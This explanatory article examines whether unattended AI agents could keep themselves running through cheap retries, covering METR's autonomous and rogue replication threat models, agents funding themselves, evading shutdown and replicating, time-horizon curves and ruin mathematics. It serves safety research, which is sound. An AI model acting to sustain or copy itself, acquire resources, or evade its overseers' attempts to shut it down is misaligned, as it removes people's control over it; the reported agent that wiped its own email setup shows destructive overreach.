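# Whether unlimited retries let unreliable AI agents survive unattended

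## What it means for an agent to survive unattended

An unattended AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model selects an action, a program carries it out with software tools, and the model uses the result to select the next one, with no person checking any step. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have asked whether such an agent could keep itself going without help, mostly because a system that could would be hard to control. Survival here means only that the agent keeps running, keeps its access to computing power, and escapes shutdown, even if it does nothing else well.

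Suppose someone leaves an agent running cheaply on a home or rented computer, using a small model that anybody can download. To pay its way, the agent has to find online work now and then, do it, and collect the money. It fails 19 times in 20. A person with that record would probably give up within a week, but the agent starts again a minute later for the price of some electricity. Whether it lasts depends on what its failures do. If they only waste time, it can keep trying until it succeeds. But it can't try again if one of them deletes its own files, spends its last money, or leads a hosting company to close its account.

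The failure rate in this example is invented, but the hardware is real. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* suggests Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory. The instructions are for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became very popular in early 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Local models*, the smallest ready-made configuration needs only 8 GiB of memory, which a basic laptop has. The same page warns that a model may load and answer a short prompt but still fail when it has to act as an agent. A low success rate with the smallest configuration would not be surprising.

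### How the loop runs

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes a loop that agents still broadly follow. An ordinary program, called the scaffolding, sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model can write out some reasoning before it writes its next action in a fixed format. The scaffolding extracts the action from the text and executes it, for example by running a command on the machine, opening a web page, or handing part of the job to a second instance of the model. It then adds the action and its outcome to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

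That growing prompt is the model's working record of what it has done. When the prompt became too long for the model to read, the simplest 2023 agents dropped the oldest actions from it. Unless such an agent has saved notes to a file, it can retry something for the tenth time with no record of the first nine attempts.

An attempt is one full try at a task, made up of many turns of the loop. In the same study, a single run at a phishing task took more than a hundred actions. A retry is any attempt after the first. Many errors don't require a retry, because the model gets an error message and corrects the command on the next turn.

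The 2023 runs stopped when the agent returned an answer or got hopelessly stuck. An agent meant to run for months needs something to restart it. OpenClaw uses a "heartbeat", which by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. OpenClaw also keeps daily logs and a long-term memory file, so a later attempt can build on notes from an earlier one.

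*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which OpenClaw agents ran around the clock on rented virtual machines while twenty researchers tried to break them. Heartbeats and other scheduled tasks often failed to fire. A software update during the study partly fixed this, but even afterwards the agents did not use these mechanisms to pursue goals without explicit instructions. They mostly asked their owners what to do. An agent like that may survive for a long time doing very little on a machine that somebody else pays for, but it would not last if it had to earn the money to run itself.

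### What the agent has to keep

To survive unattended, an agent first needs a machine that stays on and a process that restarts after a crash. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit evaluator now known as METR, tested restarting by telling four agents to make sure that the scaffolding would restart within five minutes if it stopped. All four failed. Two never started the scheduling service that the job relied on, and another got stuck trying to contact a hosting company's support desk.

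Agents had improved by early 2026, though accounts differ on how much. Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, writes on its website *OpenClaw AI Agents* that the agents found their browser broken after a restart, installed the missing libraries, and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat. The group also writes that the agents set up email when they needed it, without being told how. In *Agents of Chaos*, however, Shapira and colleagues report that email took "significant human assistance", that people had to install several tools by hand, and that reliable self-configuration was the exception. They do describe one agent that set up an email service by itself, over hours of researching providers and fixing its own mistakes. The paper is the better guide to what usually happened, because the website is a friendly introduction with self-descriptions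 that the agents helped to write. Still, the case for retries rests on successes like that one, in which an agent mostly fails but persists for hours until it has a working system.

An unattended agent also needs money or free computing power to keep running. The LessWrong essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* treats paying a model provider as the most straightforward way to stay running, with money from freelance jobs, small software businesses, hacking or scams. Conway Research, which publishes software for agents meant to fund themselves, says of such an agent, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Some cloud companies offer small servers for free, and on a household machine the owner pays for the electricity, at least until the owner looks into what the computer is doing.

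An agent also has to keep track of its credentials, a requirement that is easier to overlook. It needs logins for its server and email, and a key for the model provider if it uses one. The agents of 2023 were bad at this. One created a Bitcoin wallet, then got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access the wallet's credentials. Another set up a rented server but did not save the key pair it needed to log in. On a different task, the same agent had a valid account with a phone service but wrongly concluded that its credentials were invalid. In the first two cases, the agents lost access. The third was only a misdiagnosis, which a fresh attempt could correct.

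Finally, the agent survives only if nobody shuts it down. The hosting company, the model provider, or a family member who wants the computer back could do so. Unlike the other conditions, this one depends on what other people notice and how much they care, and an agent that fails 19 times in 20 produces many failures they could notice.

### Where the model runs

Some agents run their own model weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, on hardware they have access to. Other agents consist of a few small text files and use the internet to call a model on a company's computers. The two kinds can look the same in use, but different problems shut them down permanently.

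OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes one text file for the agent's operating instructions, another for its persona and tone, another for its name, and others for its memory. The program inserts these files into the prompt, up to a default limit of 60,000 characters in total. The files that distinguish one agent from another come to roughly 50 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte, or some twenty million times as much.

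A text-file agent can move almost anywhere in about a second. OpenClaw's instructions for moving to a new machine amount to copying the folder, pointing the configuration at it and checking that it worked. But a copy of the folder alone has no key to any model, because OpenClaw stores credentials and configuration elsewhere and warns users not to keep secrets in the folder. The agent also needs a provider that will accept its requests and someone to pay for them. If the provider closes the account, the agent can't run, even though its files are intact.

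An agent that runs on its own copy of the weights has no model provider that can cut it off and no bill for each request. But it needs a machine with enough memory, which limits where it can run, and on household hardware it has to use a weaker model, which is more likely to fail at any given task.

The two kinds can overlap. OpenClaw lets an owner set a hosted model as the first choice and a local model as the fallback, and it switches when the provider returns an error. An agent set up this way could lose its provider account and keep running on the local model, though with a lower success rate.

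The agent can also damage the text files, since it has permission to edit all of them, including its own instructions. If a required file disappears, OpenClaw inserts a note saying so and continues. The setup command can restore a default version, but whatever the agent had written there is lost unless a backup exists. Under the definition used here, the agent has survived, although it may have lost its instructions.

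### Where the question came from

The 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues was an early attempt to measure any of this. METR, then called ARC Evals, had a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates to July of that year. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install its weights and scaffolding on new machines, and recognize when a strategy is failing and switch to another. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escaping from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone had already stolen or leaked the weights.

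Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, twelve tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them far from the threshold. They also warned that the result offered little assurance about the next generation of models. Models have improved enormously since, so the 2023 failures are useful as examples of how agents go wrong, but not as a guide to how often current agents fail.

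Anthropic adopted a variant that included "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". That wording leaves out the hardest of the conditions above, which is surviving human attempts to stop the agent. METR's "rogue replication" threat model of November 2024 includes it, covering systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans and can evade attempts to shut them down. An agent running unnoticed on a forgotten server could therefore meet Anthropic's version but fail METR's because it couldn't evade people trying to shut it down.

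How reliable an agent has to be depends on whether anyone is trying to stop it. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR thought that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to manage rogue replication, because evading fraud teams and law enforcement would require them to be much more robust at much more complex operations. After that period ended, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have made one robust against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

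### How an attempt can end

An attempt can succeed, fail harmlessly so that the agent can try again, or end in ruin, a loss after which no further attempt is possible. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt achieves its task, and the ruin probability, r, is the chance that one attempt ends in ruin. In the household example, p is 1 in 20 but r is unspecified. The nineteen failures could all be harmless, or one of them could be fatal.

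Test scores usually don't help here, because they don't separate the two kinds of failure. All four agents failed the restart task from 2023, but three failed harmlessly, while the fourth would have shut itself down for good. That agent, built on Claude, wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong location, then tried to test it by killing the program the script was supposed to protect. The first command it tried did not exist on that machine, so it tried another. Kinniment and colleagues had put a stand-in on the machine in place of the agent's real scaffolding. They write that the command would have terminated the agent if the real scaffolding had been there. Because the script was wrong, nothing would have restarted it.

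Other cases are harder to classify. During the two weeks that Shapira and colleagues observed, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail, while the secret stayed in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash's owner then reinstalled everything by hand. With no owner around, an agent that could rebuild its email in a few hours would have suffered a setback, but one that couldn't, and that got all its paid work by email, would not have survived. The same command can therefore be harmless to one agent and ruin another, because an error is irreversible when the agent cannot undo its effect with the resources it has.

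People who think about these agents disagree about which outcome to watch. Some think retries are enough, because attempts take so few resources that even an agent with a poor success rate will eventually succeed. Others think irreversible errors decide the outcome, because each further attempt risks ruin and a single ruinous error is enough to end the agent. A third group looks at the population instead of the individual agent, and holds that it can last even though most copies fail, provided that the average copy sets up more than one new copy before it is lost. Copying small text files takes almost no resources, but each new copy still needs a machine, a working login and a way to pay.

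## The case that cheap retries are enough

An agent that fails 19 times in 20 can still be very likely to finish a job if it can keep trying. People who think retries are enough start from this point about probability. They also have a reply to the objection that an unreliable agent has almost no chance at a task lasting days or weeks.

### Many attempts at one task

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the household agent, p is 5%, so its chance of at least one success is 40% in 10 attempts, 64% in 20 and 99.4% in 100.

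E is the average number of attempts the agent needs to succeed. The agent always makes a first attempt. If that attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the agent is back where it started and needs an average of E more attempts. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, or 20 attempts for the household agent. That agent has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, but it needs 59 for a 95% chance and 90 for a 99% chance.

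Whether 90 attempts is a lot depends on what each one costs. Suppose the agent runs a small downloadable model on a home computer that draws 500 watts, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. An attempt that takes an hour then costs 10 cents. The average success costs $2, and even 90 attempts cost $9. If the job pays $20, the agent makes a profit even though almost all its attempts fail. It breaks even when its success rate times the payment equals the cost of one attempt, which here means a success rate of 1 in 200.

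The same agent would lose money on the same job if it ran on a rented model. At 2 cents per action, a low price for a hosted model in early 2026, an attempt of 80 actions costs $1.60 and each success costs $32 on average.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, no number of attempts helps. If p is one in a million, the agent needs a million attempts on average. The case for retries therefore depends on how fast p shrinks as tasks get longer.

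### How the success rate falls on longer tasks

METR measures the length of a task by how long human experts take to do it. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's running time, since agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

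In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a rule for how often agents succeed at tasks shorter or longer than their horizon. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however far it has got, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

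The rule fit METR's early data fairly well. It predicts that an agent can do tasks about a third as long as its horizon with 80% reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a horizon of 59 minutes and reached 80% reliability on tasks of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Humans did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

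If the hazard rate were constant, retries would help little on long tasks, because the average number of attempts needed for one success would double each time the task grew by one horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Gus Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard rate was constant, partly by analogy with human life, where the risk of death is high in infancy and then low for many years. Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard survival model with a shape parameter, κ. The hazard rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. An agent with time horizon T completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^((t/T)^κ). Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no lower.

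Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). An extra parameter always improves the fit, so Ord gave more weight to the finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put κ at about 0.6 for the typical agent. For a given horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks but less on very short ones.

METR fits a logistic curve. In the version that *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, the average number of attempts works out to 1 + (t/T)^β, where β controls how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two figures imply a β of about 1. The table gives the average number of attempts needed for one success under each curve.

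| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical agent (κ = 0.6) | Humans (κ = 0.37) | Logistic curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 horizons | 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 4 horizons | 16 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 8 horizons | 256 | 11 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 16 horizons | 65,536 | 39 | 6.9 | 17 |

This answers the objection about long tasks. On Ord's original rule, a task 16 times longer than the agent's horizon is out of reach. With κ at 0.6, it takes 39 attempts, which is tedious but possible. Each attempt also costs more, but only in proportion to its length.

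We can't tell from the data which column is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. When METR tested the curves on tasks left out of the fitting, the curves did similarly well. All of them agree near the horizon, where most of the data is, and METR's suite at the time had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Task length is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of the tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

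It is also uncertain whether a falling hazard rate means that agents overcome problems as they go, as Hamilton infers. Each data point is a whole task, so the data don't show whether the risk falls during a run. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the hazard rate were constant within each task. In that case, some of the failures on long tasks come from hard tasks, which the agent may keep failing however often it retries.

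### Starting a business as a 160-hour task

An unattended agent most needs an income, and the same formulas give a rough estimate of its chance of setting one up. Suppose a person would need 160 hours, or four working weeks, to start a small freelance business with a web presence, a way to take payment and a method of finding clients. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, that task is four horizons long. If κ is 0.7, which is within Hamilton's range, the agent's chance of succeeding on a single attempt is 0.5^(4^0.7), or about 16%. The retry formula then gives it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

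| Time horizon | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20 hours | 5% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 16% | 83% |
| 80 hours | 32% | 98% |
| 160 hours | 50% | 99.9% |

Retries help most in the middle of this table. An agent with a 10-hour horizon probably fails even with ten attempts, and one with a 160-hour horizon hardly needs retries.

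At the start of 2026 the 40-hour row looked distant. The longest measured horizon was about five hours, and at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months it would have reached 40 hours around November 2027. It got there about a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added estimates for three more models in April and May and published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update shows recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishing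 tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. Dates worked out from the old trend are therefore no longer useful, though the formula still is.

METR's results don't show that today's best agents have an 83% chance of going into business, because its tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Faisal also reports that the same models still fall short of people on work that needs judgment, which surely includes finding clients and keeping them happy. An agent's horizon for running a business could be much shorter than its horizon for writing code.

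The household agent is worse off because its small model is well behind the frontier. Suppose its horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was METR's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025. The business is then 70 horizons long. The average number of attempts needed is 71 under the logistic curve with β = 1, about 7,000 under the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, and nearly 800,000 with κ = 0.7. If the model worked at human speed, 71 attempts would take about 16 months and use $1,100 of electricity, while 7,000 would take more than a century. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's data and still disagree about whether retries work, only because they assume different curves.

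Even for a frontier model, attempts are not very cheap. At 80 actions per hour of human work, a plan that would take a human 160 hours takes 12,800 actions. At 22 cents per action, a mid-range price in early 2026, one attempt costs about $2,800, and each success costs about $17,500 on average, including the failed attempts. An agent trying to earn its first income would need another source for that money. The $17,500 figure is probably somewhat high, because it assumes that every failed attempt runs through the whole plan, and many would end early.

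The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt uses up only computing. After nine failed businesses, the agent is assumed to start the tenth with the same accounts, reputation and chance of success as the first. A real failed business might leave behind a frozen payment account or a customer demanding a refund. The formula leaves out r, the chance that an attempt ends the run for good, and even a modest r would matter over ten attempts at a month-long plan.

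### Splitting the task into checked parts

If an agent can divide its work into parts and check each part before going on, it has to repeat only the part that failed, not the whole plan.

With κ again at 0.7, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes an 80-hour task in 32% of attempts, so it needs 3.1 attempts on average. If a human reviewer at $150 an hour checks each attempt, taking a fifth as long as the task itself, and the price per action is the same as before, a success costs about $11,700. If the task is divided into eight 10-hour parts, the agent gets each part right 77% of the time and needs an average of only 1.3 attempts per part, so the whole task costs about $5,000. An unattended agent has no human reviewer, but if an automatic test did the checking for free, the cost would be about $4,300 for the undivided task and $1,800 for the divided one.

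The same curve can be used to argue that splitting a task makes success less likely. If the 160-hour business plan is divided into ten 16-hour parts, with a fresh agent for each, every agent has a 69% chance of success. But the plan needs all ten to succeed, and the chance of that is only 2.6% (0.694^10), compared with 16% for a single agent attempting the whole plan. The proposed explanation is that when κ is below 1, the beginning of a task is the riskiest part, and every fresh agent has to start there. Under a constant hazard rate, splitting would make no difference.

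The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when each part gets one try. If the agents can check a part and redo it, each part takes 1.44 attempts on average and the whole plan takes about 230 hours of work, compared with about 1,000 hours for one agent retrying the undivided plan. So splitting helps when each part ends with a reliable check, but may hurt otherwise. The harm is uncertain because it depends on the hazard rate really falling during a run. If the curve only reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, a fresh agent may be no more likely to fail than one that has been working for a week.

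Some tasks don't split into independent parts. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among many people. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. A new agent would need very good notes to take over halfway through.

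#### A million steps without an error

The most striking evidence for splitting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

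Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The system asked for at least three answers to every step and accepted one only when it led every other answer by three votes. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which were often signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

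If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the lead required to win. A model that makes one error in every thousand answers would, without voting, go wrong after about a thousand moves. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which still leaves only a 35% chance of finishing a million moves without an error. A lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion and raises the chance of an error-free run to 99.9%.

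The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. If the task is split into larger pieces, the votes have to agree on a whole sequence of moves, and the computation needed rises exponentially with the length of the sequence. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) derives the same principle from a general theory of error correction. It treats the puzzle result as a large-scale example of how agents can use small steps and cross-checks to complete a task too long for any single agent.

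Small models did well, which is perhaps the most encouraging detail for the household agent. Meyerson and colleagues compared a range of models and estimated that the full run would cost least with gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model that anybody can download. They chose gpt-4.1-mini only because its hosting service was more reliable. More advanced reasoning models had similar error rates per step and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

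The method also finishes its retries before it acts. The model proposes a move several times, and the system carries out a move only after the vote, so a wrong proposal has no effect on the puzzle unless it wins. An agent could use the same kind of vote before running a command that deletes files.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to earning a living. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Every step had one correct answer, and the model had to find it more than half the time for voting to work. A vote also can't correct an error that most of the answers share. Even in this regular puzzle, a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which the agents also split up the task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.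 Some of an unattended agent's work, such as installing a program or testing a login, can probably be divided in a similar way. Winning a client seems harder to divide, because the agent may wait days for an answer and can't send the first email again.

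## The case that one irreversible error ends the run

The retry formula gives the household agent a 99.4% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, assuming it can keep running for all 100 if needed. People who think irreversible errors decide the outcome dispute that assumption. They think the number of attempts matters much less than whether the agent succeeds before it makes an irreversible error.

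### Success before ruin

Each attempt succeeds with probability p, ruins the agent with probability r, or fails harmlessly with probability 1 − p − r. Let S be the chance that the agent ever succeeds, with no limit on attempts. The agent can succeed on the first attempt, or fail harmlessly and try again with the same chance S. So S = p + (1 − p − r)S, which gives S = p/(p + r).

Harmless failures lengthen the run, but they don't affect whether success or an irreversible error comes first. If r is 0.5%, the household agent, with its p of 5%, has a 91% chance of ever succeeding. If r is also 5%, its chance is 50%, even if the agent could make a million free attempts a second. The chance of success within n attempts is S × (1 − (1 − p − r)^n), which approaches S, the chance of ever succeeding, as n grows but never exceeds it.

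The Effective Altruism Forum post *On economics of ASI agents* estimates that an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 16% chance of setting up a freelance business on one attempt and an 83% chance within ten. It remarks that "there is nothing preventing multiple attempts." The table shows that the chances are quite different if an irreversible error can end the run.

| Chance of ruin per attempt | Success within ten attempts | Success ever |
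|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | Nearly certain |
| 1% | 80% | 94% |
| 5% | 69% | 76% |
| 10% | 59% | 62% |
| 20% | 44% | 45% |

With a 10% chance of ruin, all the attempts after the tenth add only three percentage points to the agent's chance of success, because by then 19 runs in 20 have already ended in success or ruin.

A 10% chance of ruin per attempt would require only about one ruinous action in 120,000, because the plan takes about 12,800 actions. The same post includes a guess, without supporting data, that about 5% of unsupervised ten-hour runs would have unexpected side effects, such as changed files or stray network calls. A 160-hour plan is equivalent to sixteen such runs, so if one side effect in eight were ruinous, the chance of ruin per attempt would again be about 10%. Neither calculation is a measurement, and the true figure could easily be ten times lower or several times higher.

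### Many needs in a row

An agent has to keep succeeding to stay running. It must pay its server bill every month, replace logins that expire, and find new clients when old ones leave. If it must meet k needs in turn, and p and r are the same for every attempt, its chance of meeting them all is (p/(p + r))^k.

| Chance of ruin per attempt (p = 5%) | One need | Ten needs | Fifty needs |
|---|---|---|---|
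| 0.5% | 91% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 91% | 61% |

With r at 0.5%, the household agent looks safe on any single need but will almost certainly make an irreversible error before the fiftieth. Cutting r to a tenth of that greatly improves its chances of surviving, even though 19 in 20 of its attempts still fail.

The average number of needs an agent meets before ruin is exactly p/r, which is 10 in the upper row and 100 in the lower one. With one need a month, that is ten months or a little over eight years. An agent that succeeds half the time and ruins itself on 5% of attempts has the same ratio as the household agent in the upper row, so it can expect to meet the same ten needs, with fewer failed attempts. A more capable model therefore lasts longer only if its success rate rises by a larger factor than its rate of ruin.

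The formula is also more favorable to unreliable agents than people who make this case sometimes suggest. An agent with a 5% success rate can operate for years if ruin is rare enough. The case therefore depends on r being large compared with p in practice, which can only be settled by measuring error rates.

### Going broke while trying

These formulas assume the agent can wait indefinitely for a success, which can be roughly true for a while. *Personality self replicators*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that an agent on free hosting may also have its owner's credit card number or a browser logged in to a payment account, but that over time it will probably have to raise money. Once it does, a long run of failures can leave it with no money, even if each failure is harmless by itself.

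The standard model for this is gambler's ruin. Suppose that in each period an agent has a 55% chance of gaining one unit of money and a 45% chance of losing one, so it makes a profit on average. Let x be the chance that its reserve ever falls one unit below its current level. Either the agent loses a unit in the next period, or it gains one and its reserve later falls by two, so x = 0.45 + 0.55x². The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the smaller one is correct when the odds favor the agent. To go broke from a reserve of ten units, the agent must fall to nine, then to eight, and so on down to zero. Each of these ten steps has probability x, so the chance of going broke is (0.45/0.55)^10, or 13%. It is 37% with a reserve of five units and under 2% with twenty.

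At even odds or worse, the agent is certain to go broke eventually, whatever its starting reserve. Even good odds don't protect someone who starts with very little. Sigman's (2009) lecture notes give the example of a gambler who starts with $1, wins each $1 bet 60% of the time, and still has a two-in-three chance of eventually going broke.

A real agent would have small, steady costs and receive larger payments only occasionally, so its starting balance matters even more. Suppose the household agent has to pay for its own electricity, at the earlier figures of 10 cents an attempt and $20 a success. It makes a profit on average, but if it starts with $1, it can afford only ten attempts, and 60% of the time they all fail. Starting with $5 cuts that risk to about 8%. The first success pays for another 200 attempts, after which the agent is very unlikely to go broke.

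On the hosted model from the earlier example, each attempt costs $1.60 and the same agent loses an average of 60 cents per attempt, so it is certain to run out of money eventually. A reserve of $160 would last about 270 attempts.

Retrying faster helps when the risk depends on elapsed time. Suppose the owner has a 1% chance each day of noticing the agent and switching it off, and nothing else can ruin it. At one attempt a day, the household agent succeeds before being switched off 83% of the time. At ten a day, that rises to 98%, because each attempt carries only a tenth of a day's risk. This advantage doesn't extend to errors that the attempts themselves cause.

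### Learning when mistakes are permanent

With a fixed ratio of p to r, no agent lasts forever, because a number below 1 shrinks towards zero when repeatedly multiplied by itself. An agent can last indefinitely only if its risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk of ruin is 9% for the first need and halves for each one after it, the agent has an 83% chance of never being ruined. If the risk instead falls from 9% to half of that at the second need, a third of it at the third, and so on, ruin is eventually certain, though the agent has an even chance of getting through a thousand needs.

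An agent can't learn from a ruinous error by making it, which limits how far it can reduce the risk by learning from experience. Much of machine learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that every mistake is recoverable.

#### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. Their agent acts in an unknown environment that never resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The environment can be any whose probabilities are computable. An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, with probability 1 in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. A weakly optimal agent needs to do this only on average over time. Both standards are lenient because an agent that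 has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches the maximum, meaning nearly perfect rewards forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either the event happens, or the situations that allow it stop recurring with positive long-run frequency.

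If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gave up on some plan after 100 tries. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximal rewards forever after the 101st try. Because the agent has to do well in every computable environment, it must try again. If each try carries a probability of destruction of at least ε, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero. This is the same formula used in the case for retries, with destruction in place of success.

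One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tested it, so he was not asymptotically optimal by the theorem's standard.

Language-model agents don't try every possible plan, and they start with a great deal of knowledge about which plans are bad. The theorem also gives no timescale, since ε could be tiny, and Cohen and colleagues note that an agent with a copy running on another machine might not count as destroyed. So the theorem doesn't predict what will happen to the household agent, but it does show that an agent can't explore without limit and end up both fully informed and safe.

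#### Asking for help

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to find out whether an action is safe by trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when asking is enough in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, their agent sees a situation and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. This is the same calculation as for k needs, except that the risk can differ from round to round. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

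They also assume "local generalization". If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, its payoff differs from the payoff for the mentor's correct action by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

Their negative result applies to any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. As T grows, the agent's worst-case expected regret goes to 1, which means that in some environments the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

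The construction shows that catastrophe can be almost certain even when each mistake carries little risk. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections, each with its own safe action, so learning the safe action for one section tells the agent nothing about the next. With L at 1, 10,000 sections and a million rounds, each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks about hardly any of the sections guesses wrong about half the time, and its chance of getting through all million rounds is about four in a million.

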